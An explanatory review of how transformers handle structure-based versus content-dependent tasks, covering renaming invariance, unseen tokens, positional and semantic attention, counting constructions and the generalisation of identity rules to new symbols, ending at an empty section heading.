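# Structure-based and content-dependent tasks: what models learn about positions, counts and particular items, and how it carries over to new items

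## Two kinds of task and what an unseen item does to each

Neural networks that process sequences of words, names or symbols can be given two kinds of task. In a structure-based task, the answer depends only on the positions of the items and which of them repeat, as when the network must decide whether a list of names begins and ends with the same name. In a content-dependent task, the answer depends on which particular items appear, as when the network must decide whether the first name on the list belongs to a Nobel laureate. The difference matters most when a name did not appear in training. A rule about positions and repetitions still applies to a new name, but a memorised list of laureates won't include it. A trained network may not have learned the rule, however, and much of the research in this area examines whether it has.

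### How a transformer represents an item

An item is the unit a task is about, such as a word, a name, a protein or a product. A language model receives it as one or more tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a long list of numbers. Each time the model predicts the next token badly, training slightly adjusts its weights (the numbers that make up the network), including the embeddings.

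Most current language models are transformers. The standard design adds a position code to each token's embedding and passes the resulting vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe attention as essentially a weighted sum. The layer compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each position it can reach, turns the scores into weights, and uses them to add up "value" vectors from those positions. Feed-forward layers transform the vector at each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. Comparing two positions therefore requires attention, whereas a feed-forward layer can respond to anything a single vector already contains, such as the identity of an item. Every layer adds its output to a running vector for the position, called the residual stream, and the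 model uses the final vector to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

A model can answer from associations that training stored in its weights (in-weights learning) or from the current input, with the weights unchanged (in-context learning). *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with the word "green". A model has probably stored the fact that "green" is usually an adjective, but it can still treat the word as a noun in a sentence about a child who sat on the main green.

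An unseen item causes a problem at the first step, when the model looks up its embedding. Işık and Li (2026) point out in *Names Don't Matter* that a fixed embedding table has no entry for a symbol outside the training vocabulary. A row reserved in advance for such a symbol gets no training as an input, so the later layers receive a vector they haven't learned to use. This need not matter for some tasks.

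### A definition by renaming

Write x for an input, f(x) for the correct answer and π for a renaming, a one-to-one swap of items for other items. Then πx is the same input with every item swapped, positions and repetitions intact. A task is structure-based if one of these equations holds for every renaming:

- f(πx) = f(x), when the answer is a label such as "yes" or "3";
- f(πx) = πf(x), when the answer is itself an item.

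If even one renaming breaks the equation, the task is content-dependent. Logicians use the same idea of renaming when they call λx.x+1 and λy.y+1 alpha-equivalent. The two are the same function because x and y only mark a place.

The swap usually leaves some words of the input alone, such as the word "same" in a question about whether two names are the same. Işık and Li therefore split the vocabulary into interchangeable tokens, which a renaming may shuffle among themselves, and tokens with fixed identities, which it may not change. But any task will pass the swap test if one exempts enough words. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) instead admits only the renamings that preserve whatever fixed relation the task relies on, such as memorised pairs. A swap that breaks up a pair produces a different task. By that standard,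 even a question about membership in a set has symmetries, namely swaps of members for members and of non-members for non-members. With 50 members among 100 items, though, only about one renaming in 10^29 leaves the set intact.

The word "content" has a second use in work on how transformers encode position. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) uses "content only" to describe a task in which letters are paired with digits and the model must return the digit paired with a given letter. "Content" here means the opposite of location, because the model finds the letter by matching it. The task is structure-based by the renaming test, since replacing the letters and digits with others changes the correct answer correspondingly.

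### One hundred names and a hidden set

Take 100 made-up names. Training uses 80 of them and the other 20 never appear. Every input is a list of six names, repeats allowed. Before any training, someone tosses a fair coin for each of the 100 names and puts the name into a hidden set S if the coin lands heads. The network then trains on lists of the 80 names, with the correct answers to four questions. Suppose the coin put "dax" into S and left "toma" out. Here is one list, and the same list after a renaming:

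| Question | dax, wug, fep, dax, blick, dax | toma, fep, lurn, toma, wug, toma | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which item stands third? | fep | lurn | structure-based (answer is an item) |
| How often does the first item occur? | 3 | 3 | structure-based (answer is a label) |
| Are the first and last items the same? | yes | yes | structure-based (answer is a label) |
| Is the first item in S? | yes | no | content-dependent |

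For the first three questions, the correct answers for lists of the 80 trained names determine the correct answers for lists of all 100. A list of six contains at most six different names, so any list with unseen names can be renamed to use only trained ones. The defining equation then converts the answer for the renamed list into the answer for the original. When the answer is a label, it depends only on which positions hold the same name. Six positions allow only 203 such patterns, compared with a trillion possible lists. When the answer is an item, that item must appear in the list. Otherwise, swapping it with another absent name would change the answer but not the list, which is impossible because each list has only one correct answer.

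The fourth question has no such workaround. The coin flip for an unseen name is independent of everything the learner can use, including the 80 labels, every training list and its own random starting weights, so any guess has a one-half probability of being right. The 20 missing labels can come out in 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally likely ways, all compatible with the training data, and any guess about a given name is right in exactly half of them. A bigger network or more lists of the same 80 names would not improve these odds.

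That 50% is an expected accuracy, and on any one draw of 20 coins a guesser has about a 13% chance of getting 13 or more answers right. The 50% limit also depends on tossing a fair coin separately for each name. If the coin favoured heads, always answering "yes" would beat 50%. If S had to contain exactly 50 names and 45 of them were among the trained 80, only 5 of the other 20 would be members, and always answering "no" would be right three times in four. The limit applies only when the unseen name comes first, because the other five names don't affect the answer.

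*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) formally models the same situation as "arbitrary facts", where chance picks one correct answer for each prompt, independently of all other prompts. Its main example is birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one. The paper derives a lower bound on the error rate of a base model, which has only learned to predict text. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate the probability of things not yet seen. The bound assumes calibration, roughly that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, and a model that answers "I don't know" can get below it. Abstaining is also the only sure way to avoid errors on the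 20 unseen names. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contrasts such facts with systematic ones like arithmetic, where there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce errors.

### When the set follows a visible feature

Now let S be exactly the names ending in "-ix". The fourth question is still content-dependent, because replacing a name in "-ix" with a name in "-um" changes the answer. But the 80 labels now help predict the other 20. If coin flips decided membership, it would match the ending on all 80 names only about once in 10^24 tries, so a learner that picks up the match can reasonably extend it to unseen names, and can score 100% on them. If the ending matches membership only nine times in ten, the highest achievable score is 90%.

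The feature has to be visible to the model, however, and a person reading the names may misjudge whether it is. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which reaches a model as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as eight letters. If each made-up name is a single token, the untrained embedding of an unseen name contains no trace of its spelling, and the model is back at 50%. If the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits off "-ix" as a separate token, that token has appeared many times in training. The question then passes the test for a structure-based task if one takes the item to be the stem alone, treating the ending as a fixed word and renaming only the stems.

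Embeddings can also carry features that the spelling does not show. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so a word that is missing from the 80 labelled examples but common in the text used for earlier training already has an embedding that contains useful information. Strictly, such a word is unseen only in the labelled examples. Işık and Li make the related point that image classifiers can recognise classes without labelled examples by relying on relationships of meaning learned in large-scale pretraining, whereas a bare variable name has no such relationships.

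### Counts, occurrences and new combinations

An item's count is the number of times it occurs within one input, and its corpus frequency is the number of times it occurred in the training data. "Dax" has a count of 3 in the list above whether it occurred ten or ten million times in training. Renaming items doesn't change the pattern of counts, but it can change corpus frequency, as when a rare name replaces a common one.

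Occurring in a list also differs from belonging to S, because reading the list is enough to tell whether "fep" occurs in it but not whether "fep" is in S. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested occurrence with random tokens. They showed language models short sequences, each with a label that depended on which of two target tokens it contained, and asked for the label of a new sequence. Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, chose correctly in 99.4% of cases when the sequences had no distracting tokens and in 66.9% when they had ten. Even with ten distractors, the task required no knowledge of the particular tokens from outside the prompt.

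The easiest mistake is to confuse new combinations with new items. The 80 trained names make about 262 billion different lists of six, so nearly every test list will be new even if every name in it is familiar. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) makes this distinction when measuring how well BERT, an early transformer language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. On natural sentences, the error rate was 3.3% for subject–verb pairs that had occurred together in training and 8.8% for pairs that had not. The 8.8% figure is evidence that BERT learned a rule that extends beyond stored pairs. It doesn't show whether the rule extends to unseen words, because BERT had an embedding for every subject and verb in the test.

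### The kind of task does not fix the solution

The renaming equations describe correct answers, but they can also be applied to a model M in place of f. M(πx) = πM(x) then means that renaming the input changes the model's output only by the same renaming. Işık and Li build a transformer for which they can prove this, and they use a score for models without such a proof. The score is computed by giving the model several renamed versions of an input, undoing the renaming on each output, and counting the distinct results. It is 1 if all the results agree and 0 if all differ. It does not measure accuracy, since a model that answers "yes" to everything scores 1.

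A structure-based task always has a solution of this kind, but the network may learn a different one. To tell whether the first and last names are the same, it could store the 80 matching pairs among the 6,400 ordered pairs of trained names and answer "no" to everything else. It would be right on every list of trained names, so testing it on new lists of those names could not distinguish it from a network that compares the two positions. But it would be wrong on every list that begins and ends with the same unseen name.

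Trained models often fall between the two. Niu and colleagues had Pythia models copy sequences of random tokens, which is a structure-based task. Models with 410 million parameters or more copied common words almost perfectly but were less accurate with rarer tokens. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation between accuracy and a token's place in the tokenizer's list, where rarer tokens tend to come later, was −0.76. There would be no such correlation if copying didn't depend on which token was being copied. The stage of training also matters. Anand and colleagues replaced nouns and adjectives with random vectors in sentences of the form "the dog is happy". Early in training, BERT-style models could use position to tell the nouns from the adjectives, but they had dropped to chance by the end.

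Performance on unseen items also depends on the architecture. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (Tupper and Shahriari, 2016) proves that certain learning algorithms cannot extend a sameness rule to new inputs unless they train on virtually all possible inputs. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2020) shows that for standard deep networks the outcome depends on how the inputs are encoded. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) writes structure-based tasks as templates with placeholders and proves that classical fully-connected networks fail on unseen symbols however much data they get. Transformers succeed when the answer is a label and the training data are plentiful and varied enough. But the paper also proves that when the answer is the unseen symbol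 itself, transformers with large embeddings fail even to copy it. A transformer might therefore compare first and last names correctly for all 100 names and still be unable to produce the third name on the list when that name is new.

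## Answering from positions and counts

A transformer's attention weights determine which tokens it combines, and it has to combine the right ones to answer from positions and repetitions. The weight on a token depends on the token's position in positional attention, and on its identity in semantic attention, which some papers call symbolic. Positional attention is enough to find the third name on a list, because the network can attend to the third position whatever name is there. Semantic attention can be used to check whether the last name also occurs earlier, because the last token can attend to tokens that match it.

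*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) precisely defines positional and symbolic behavior for an attention head, a part of an attention layer with its own queries and keys. Looking from position i, the head gives each earlier position j a score. The head is positional on that input if the score depends on j but not on the key vector there, and symbolic if it depends on the key vector but not on j. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) explain in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* that when the tokens are shuffled, a positional head keeps its weights on the same positions, while a symbolic head's weights move with the tokens.

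Many attention heads use both position and content. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) splits the attention weights in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into a factor for position and a factor for content. Multiplying the two factors for each token and rescaling the products to sum to one gives the attention weights. In some heads the position factor favours nearby tokens, in some it is spread widely and declines slowly with distance, and in some it treats all positions about equally.

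The distinction between positional and semantic attention doesn't match the distinction between structure-based and content-dependent tasks. A semantic head that matches each name to its copies helps with structure-based tasks such as counting, but one that looks for members of the hidden set S must have learned the particular items. Positional attention can feed a later layer that responds to particular items, so it doesn't guarantee that the whole network will work on new ones.

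### More data can shift a network from position to meaning

When positions and identities both help to predict the answer, the amount of training data can determine which of them fits best. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, worked this out for an attention layer simple enough to analyse mathematically. A "teacher" with fixed weights produces the correct outputs, and a "student" layer learns to reproduce them. Each input is a sentence of two tokens, and each token is a vector of d random numbers. For each position, the teacher outputs a mixture of the two tokens, with these mixing weights:

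(1 − ω) · softmax(xQ★Q★ᵀxᵀ/d) + ω · A

Here x holds the two tokens as rows, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. The matrix A is purely positional. In the paper's main example, it takes 60% of the output from the token at the same position and 40% from the other token. The softmax term is semantic because its scores depend on how strongly each token points along a hidden direction Q★. The number ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the teacher is positional.

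The task is structure-based when ω = 1, since the mixture is 60/40 whatever the tokens are. For any smaller ω, replacing a token can change the mixture, so the task is content-dependent. But the relevant feature can be read from the token's vector, just as the ending "-ix" can be read from a made-up name. A student that finds Q★ can therefore apply it to new tokens, which it must do at test time because every test token is a new random vector.

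The student adds a fixed position code to each token and learns a single vector Q for both queries and keys. Cui and colleagues found two competing solutions. In the positional solution, Q overlaps with the position codes but not with Q★, and in the semantic solution the reverse is true. Which solution has the lower training loss depends on α = n/d, where n is the number of training sentences and d is the dimension. The experiments use d = 1,000, so α = 1 means 1,000 sentences.

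The positional solution prevails below a threshold α_c, and the semantic solution prevails above it. The threshold generally rises with ω, because each example contains less information about Q★ when the teacher is more positional. It makes sense that the ratio n/d matters, since the student must estimate the d unknown numbers in Q★ from n sentences, whereas the position codes are given. Cui and colleagues checked the theory at ω = 0.3 by training students with gradient descent, and the measured overlaps and errors agreed well with the predictions.

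They also compared the student with a linear layer, which can only use position. With two tokens, this layer has four weights, and in the limit that the theory covers it learns the teacher's average mixing weights. At ω = 0.3, the attention layer did worse than this baseline below α_c. One likely reason is that the tokens themselves still affect the scores in its "positional" solution. The attention layer beat the baseline only when there was enough data to pass a second threshold, α_l, which was at least as high as α_c in every setting the team tried.

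The thresholds describe which solution fits the training data best, but training may not reach that solution. To reach the semantic solution, the team started gradient descent at Q★, which is unknown in real training. From random starting points, training could end in either solution or get stuck somewhere else. The derivation also assumes very large n and d, and it leaves one step about the convergence of an algorithm unproved. It shows that a sharp switch from position to content is possible, but it can't predict when a language model would make such a switch.

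### How language models retrieve one half of a pair

Trained language models use position too, but they don't rely on it alone. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models find an item that the prompt has paired with another. Suppose a prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. This is a structure-based task, since renaming the people and the foods renames the answer along with them. The paper distinguishes three ways to get from "Tim" to "tea":

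- The positional mechanism works out that the question concerns the fourth pair and retrieves the food from the fourth pair.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains "Tim" and retrieves the food from it.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that leads directly to "tea".

The reflexive mechanism is useful because a token in these models can only collect information from earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't hold information about tea, so the model can't find out who loves tea by searching for a "Tim" vector marked with tea. It can instead go to "tea", where the vector can hold a pointer that came from "Tim", and follow that pointer back.

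In normal use all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used interchange interventions to make them predict different answers. They ran the model on two prompts and copied an internal vector from the second run into the run on the original prompt. The second prompt might state that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and ask what Ann loves. The copied vector came from the last token, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. If it carries the position "second pair", the model should now answer "jam", which is in the second pair of the original prompt. If it carries the name "Ann", the answer should be "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original prompt. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the vector makes no difference, the model should still answer "tea".

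When the prompt contained 20 groups of items, the positional signal determined the answer of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, almost alone if it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. If it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one indicated, so the signal was still present but imprecise. Where the positional signal was weak, the model relied on the lexical and reflexive signals, which were much more precise. It relied mainly on the reflexive signal when the item it had to find stood first in its group, and mainly on the lexical signal when the item stood last.

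The same pattern appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When the team varied the number of groups from 3 to 20 in two of the models, the positional signal worked at both ends of the list at every length but weakened in the middle as the list grew. This helps explain why earlier studies, some of which used only two or three groups, could account for the models' behaviour with position alone.

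Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how much each mechanism contributes by fitting a simple formula to gemma-2-2b-it's responses. The formula scores each group in the list by adding three terms. The positional term is a bell curve centred on the group indicated by position, and the curve can be wider for some groups than for others. The lexical and reflexive terms each add a spike at a single group. The data covered all 8,000 combinations of groups that the three signals could point to, with 150 interventions for each combination. On a scale where 1 means the formula's probability distribution is identical to the model's, the formula scored about 0.95. A version that used only position, treated as a spike, scored 0.44, which is worse than the roughly 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. Replacing the bell curve with a spike in the full formula lowered its score to about 0.85,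 and removing the positional term lowered it to about 0.67.

Position alone scored low in interventions that deliberately made the signals disagree, so the low score doesn't mean that the model answers ordinary questions badly. When the team made the positional signal agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer both signals indicated.

To test the reflexive mechanism, the team checked whether the copied vector simply contained the answer "pie" rather than a pointer to it. They changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that didn't occur in the original prompt. Copying the vector before the retrieval step didn't make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. So the earlier vector held something that worked only if the item was in the original prompt. When the team removed the items that the lexical and reflexive signals needed,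 the model fell back on its imprecise information about position.

### New items, new orders and longer lists

A purely positional head gives the same weights after any renaming, so new items don't change where it attends. The answer can still be wrong, because the network must also pass on what the head finds and may be unable to output an unseen name. The positional mechanism in language models also depends on comparing items. Before the model can retrieve the food from the fourth pair, it has to match "Tim" in the question to "Tim" in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used only familiar words and labels, so their results don't show whether this matching works for names that weren't in the model's training data.

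If the answer is always third in training, a network can learn to copy the third item, and it will then be wrong when the answer is elsewhere. Position can also be a temporary shortcut, as when a model decides which of two things is larger from the order in which the question mentions them. The interventions on paired items also show that relying on position fails when the order changes. Ann is second in one prompt and first in the other, so carrying over "second pair" produces Joe's jam instead of Ann's ale.

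Longer inputs make positional information less precise even when the order stays the same. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. With that much filler, the positional information nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The lexical signal also weakened. They suggest that these two effects together could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

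Urrutia and colleagues compared positional and symbolic attention by training a 12-layer transformer, with one head per layer, on two similar tasks. In the number task, the model reads a number, goes back that many places, and repeats this for up to four steps until it reaches a letter. In the letter task, each step leads to an earlier pair that begins with a given letter. The model learned both tasks. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, and the model learned chains of one to four steps at nearly the same time. The number task also needed positional heads, and the model learned one-step chains first and longer ones gradually. On inputs longer than those in training, the model could solve the letter task at substantially greater lengths than the number task.

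The reason lies partly in the way many transformers encode position. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the angle between a query and a key reflects their distance. Urrutia and colleagues show that a positional head can work by giving all tokens the same key and rotating each query so that it lines up only with the key at the right distance.

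A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why length makes this hard. With a single rotation speed, n positions become n points on a circle, so at least two of them lie within 360/n degrees of each other. If the query points exactly at one of these two, the other's score is at least cos(360°/n) times as large. The gap is therefore up to 19% of the score for 10 positions, but at most 0.2% for 100. To separate the two positions equally well, the head would need scores about 100 times as large. Real models combine many rotation speeds, which eases the problem, but a head that recognises a letter avoids it because it doesn't have to tell neighbouring positions apart.

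### Counting by comparison and counting by inventory

Counting doesn't require positions, because reordering a list doesn't change how often each item occurs in it. In the histogram task, a network receives a list and must replace each item with the number of times it occurs. For [A, B, D, D, B, B], the correct output is [1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3]. Renaming the letters doesn't change the output, so the task is structure-based.

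The counting task nevertheless has solutions that depend on knowing the items. Cui and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of 15 letters from an alphabet of 15. They fixed some weights at zero so that attention could respond only to positions in one version and only to letters in another. Both versions got more than 99.8% of the counts right. When the team let the fixed weights change, altered the network slightly and trained it further, each version kept its way of counting. In the letter version, identical letters attended more to each other. In the position version, the attention weights were nearly the same for every list, so attention only mixed the letters together and the feed-forward layer had to do the counting.

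Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, use explicit weights to explain both kinds of solution, which they call relation-based and inventory-based counting. Their networks have one attention layer without position codes and one feed-forward layer with p hidden neurons. The alphabet has T items, the lists have length L, and the embeddings have d dimensions.

Relation-based counting compares the items in the list with each other. In one version, which has no softmax, each item's embedding is the sum of two vectors. The first is the item's own unit vector, which is at right angles to those of all other items. The second, c, is the sum of all these unit vectors and is the same for every item. With 32 possible items (T = 32), the dot product of two different items' embeddings is 34, and that of an item's embedding with itself is 35. The attention layer uses these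 products as weights. A single hidden neuron then projects the result onto c. All embeddings have the same component along c, so the neuron in effect adds up the weights.

For B in the example list, three comparisons give 35 and three give 34, which makes 207. The original token, still present in the residual stream, adds 1 to make 208. The neuron subtracts a fixed 205, leaving 3, the correct count. For D, the total before subtraction is 207, which leaves 2. The same neuron works for all 32 items because its output depends only on how many comparisons give 35 rather than 34, not on which item is being counted.

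In inventory-based counting, the attention layer averages all the tokens without needing to compare them. The feed-forward layer can then count any item in the alphabet because it has a separate hidden neuron for each, which requires p to be at least T. Each neuron measures how much of its own item is in the vector it receives and subtracts 1. At a position that holds B, the average contributes 3/6 to the neuron for B, and the residual stream contributes another 1. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.5, which corresponds to a count of 3. The neuron for D receives only 2/6, which falls below zero after the subtraction, so the neuron outputs 0.

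Softmax makes relation-based counting difficult because the attention weights at each position must add up to 1, however often an item occurs. Every token carries the same amount of c, so the mixture does too, and a neuron that reads this direction receives the same input whatever the count. Adding a special start token to the beginning of every list solves the problem. The start token doesn't count as an item, but it takes a share of the attention, which shrinks as an item occurs more often. In the construction by Behrens and colleagues, with T = 32 and L = 10, an item gives the start token a weight of 0.188 if it occurs once, 0.152 if it occurs three times and 0.091 if it fills the whole list. The network can compute the count from how much of the start token ends up in the mixture.

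Trained networks largely followed these predictions. Behrens and colleagues trained five networks for each of many combinations of d and p, with T = 32 and L = 10. Networks with a start token came close to 100% accuracy once d was greater than 32, even with a single hidden neuron. Networks with neither softmax nor a start token did about as well. Networks with softmax but no start token got close to 100% only when the embedding and the hidden layer were both about as large as the alphabet or larger. One such network, with d = p = 32, reached 99.47%.

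The trained networks also resembled the constructions internally, although their weights weren't identical. One network with a start token and two hidden neurons reached 99.9% accuracy, and its weight on the start token varied with the count. When the team fed its hidden layer artificial mixtures, the predicted count changed with the amount of start token and hardly depended on which other items were present. In inventory-type networks, by contrast, the prediction depended mainly on how much of the current item was present.

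When a network has enough capacity for both methods, its accuracy on the 32 known items can't show which one it uses. Behrens and colleagues examined the hidden-layer weights but couldn't determine whether such networks use one method or a superposition of both.

### Why long lists and real words are harder to count

Counting by comparison doesn't automatically extend to longer lists. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) studies how a single attention layer can count the spaces in a text, using a special token at the end. With softmax, n spaces in a row move the layer's output a fraction n/(n + γ) of the way from the special token's vector to the space's vector, where γ is the weight on the special token relative to the weight on one space. If γ = 1, the first space moves the output halfway, but the tenth moves it less than 1% of the distance.

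A larger γ makes the steps more even but also smaller, so the rest of the network must magnify them. If the network outputs the count as a single number that must round to the right value, γ and the magnification must both grow with the square of the maximum length. The network can split the magnification between two vectors, so each vector's length needs to grow only in proportion to the maximum length. Attention without softmax avoids this growth because each space adds an equal step. A network can keep its vectors short by storing a separate output vector for every possible count, as the networks of Behrens and colleagues do. The storage then grows with the maximum length, and in the constructions by Shaffy and colleagues the margin between neighbouring counts shrinks. These results concern which weights could solve the task, and training may not find them.

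In full language models, counting also depends on what the items are. Behrens and colleagues gave Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two fairly small, older models, lists of ten letters, animals or months and asked how often an item occurred. Accuracy varied with the type of item, and for some types the models were rarely right about counts above five. A method that only compared items would work equally well for animals and months. The models did better when the question named the item than when it gave the item's position, in which case they mostly answered "3".

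*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) complicates the usual explanations for counting errors, which are that the tokenizer splits words or that softmax loses precision on long lists. It reports that models from different training families give characteristically different wrong numbers for identical prompts, and that lists of words the tokenizer splits into more pieces can be easier to count than lists of common words. It also cites studies of related tasks in which a correct count was present inside the model but did not reach the output. A wrong count is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to compare the items.

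### Item 33

Behrens and colleagues tested their networks on the 32 items of the training alphabet. The following derivation, which is not theirs, uses their published weights to calculate what would happen with a 33rd item. Suppose a list of ten contains three copies of item 33 and seven known items. Suppose also that item 33 has an embedding of length one at right angles to everything the network has learned to use, which requires at least 33 dimensions. This idealises an untrained embedding, since random vectors with many dimensions tend to be nearly at right angles.

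An inventory has no neuron for item 33. At a position that holds item 33, each of the 32 neurons measures only its own item's share of the average. That share is at most 7/10 here, so every neuron is below zero after subtracting 1 and outputs zero. The output layer therefore receives the same input whether item 33 occurs once or nine times. With the published output weights, it returns 1, the lowest possible count. Adding softmax attention that compares items doesn't help, because there is still no neuron for item 33.

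Relation-based counting also fails on new items, even though its attention layer can compare items without a list of known ones. In the version without softmax or a start token, item 33 has a dot product of 1 with its own copies and 0 with all other items, so the comparison works. But the hidden neuron measures only the direction c, and item 33 has no component along c. The neuron therefore measures 0, subtracts 341 (the fixed amount for lists of ten) and does not activate, so the network again outputs 1. The new item also makes the counts of known items wrong. Each known item should get 34 points for every different item in the list, but it gets none for the three copies of item 33. This leaves it about 100 points short, and the network outputs a count of 1 for it as well.

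The start token doesn't enable the network to count item 33 correctly. Without softmax, item 33 has a dot product of 0 with the start token, so it never picks up the vector the network uses to determine the count. With softmax, item 33 gives the start token some weight, which varies with the count. However, the signal that reaches the output layer is 1.4 for three copies, whereas known items produce signals between 3.8 for a count of ten and 6.8 for a count of one. The output layer treats any signal below that range as a count of ten.

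The failures disappear in all three relation-based versions if the embedding of item 33 has the same component along the shared direction as the known embeddings. For the version without softmax or a start token, this requires adding 33/32 of c to the item's own vector. Its dot product is then about 35.03 with itself and about 34.03 with known items, so each copy again adds 1 more than a known item does. The neuron has a value of 3.31, which the output layer correctly maps to 3. For the versions with a start token, the embedding needs a dot product of 1 with the start token.

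| Published construction | Does attention distinguish item 33 from the others? | Answer without the shared direction | Answer with the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, simple averaging | no | 1 | does not apply |
| Inventory, softmax attention | yes | 1 | does not apply |
| Comparison, no softmax or start token | yes | 1 | 3 |
| Comparison, start token, no softmax | yes | 1 | 3 |
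| Comparison, start token and softmax | yes | 10 | 3 |

*Correct answer: 3. For the construction with a start token and no softmax, the neuron's fixed offset is set so that known items come out right.*

To count an item that has no detector of its own, a network must therefore compare the item's copies, and the result must reach the output in a form that the later layers can use. With the published weights, a small error can prevent this. If exactly c is added to item 33, instead of 33/32 of c, the shared part is only 3% too weak, but item 33 then has the same dot product, 33, with itself as with every known item, and the network again answers 1.

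These weights are hand-built, and a trained network may tolerate larger deviations. But the trained network that used a start token and reached 99.9% accuracy had a similar requirement, since the overlaps between its item embeddings and the start token clustered around one value. Training produced that alignment for the 32 items in the data, and an untrained embedding would have the same overlap only by chance.

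## Learning sameness and other relations so that they hold for unseen symbols

A hand-built network can compare two items that are both new to it. Long before transformers existed, psychologists argued about whether training would produce such a network. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, claimed that the standard networks of the time could not learn to extend a universal rule to arbitrary new items. People do this easily. Someone told "if glork then frum" and then "glork" infers "frum", despite never having met either word. Marcus accepted that some setting of a network's weights could carry out such a rule, but argued that training would not find it.

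In an example from Marcus (2003), *Relations between Variables*, the training data map the strings 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 to themselves, and the test string is 1111. People answer 1111, but some networks answer 1110, which fits the data equally well because every training string ends in 0. These networks give that answer because the usual training method changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the unit that the weight comes from. The last input unit is always 0 in training, so its outgoing weights keep their random starting values, while the last output unit learns to stay off. The other output units learn to copy, but each has its own weights, so what they learn does not transfer to the last one.

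Infants seem to manage what these networks could not. Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-word "sentences" with either an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", or an ABB pattern. They then played sentences made of new words. The infants looked longer at flashing lights when the accompanying sentence broke the pattern they had heard, so they had apparently learned something that did not depend on the particular words.

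By 2003 Marcus had also narrowed his claim. If a single input unit represents a number by its level of activity, a single connection with a weight of 1 copies every number, familiar or not. The difficulty arises when a bank of units represents the input, because the network may learn to copy some of the units and not others. Networks nearly always need a bank of units to represent words and letters.

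### Swapping two letters in one position

Tupper and Shahriari turned the informal claim into a theorem. In their example, every word has two letters, and a word is good if its letters match. The training data contain no word with Y or Z in second place. The map σ swaps Y and Z only in second place, so σ(YY) = YZ, σ(AZ) = AY and σ(CE) = CE. This map is not a renaming, because a renaming would swap the letters in both positions. It would turn YY into ZZ, which is also a good word, whereas σ turns YY into a bad one.

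Write L(D, w) for the rating that a learning algorithm L gives to the word w after training on the data D. The theorem has two conditions:

- L(σ(D), σ(w)) = L(D, w), so applying the swap to both the training data and the test word leaves the rating unchanged.
- σ(D) = D, so the swap leaves the training data unchanged.

The proof takes two steps:

L(D, w) = L(σ(D), σ(w)) = L(D, σ(w))

The first equality is the condition on the algorithm, and the second follows from the condition on the data. Setting w = YY gives L(D, YY) = L(D, YZ), so the algorithm gives the good word and the bad one the same rating. When training involves chance, such as random starting weights, the same argument applies to the average rating over many training runs.

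The data satisfy the theorem's condition on them because no training word has Y or Z in second place. A feedforward network satisfies the condition on the algorithm if every letter has its own input unit in each position. The swap then only exchanges the labels on two units whose random starting weights come from the same distribution. Tupper and Shahriari argue informally that an algorithm can escape the theorem only by explicitly checking for identity or by tying together its treatment of the two letters. A transformer has such a tie because it uses the same embedding for Y in either position. Exchanging two rows of its embedding table would therefore swap Y and Z in both positions, which renames the letters instead of applying σ.

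To test the theorem, Tupper and Shahriari trained networks with one, two or three hidden layers on the 24 matching pairs from AA to XX, rated 1, and on 48 random mismatched pairs drawn from the same 24 letters, rated 0. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different random seeds and averaged the ratings. The networks rated AA near 1, but YY and ZZ only around 0.3, and extra layers didn't help. Mismatched pairs that contained Y or Z scored between about 0.3 and 0.5. A third of the training pairs were rated 1, so 0.3 is close to the rating expected from a network that had learned nothing about the new letters.

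### How the code for a letter changes the result

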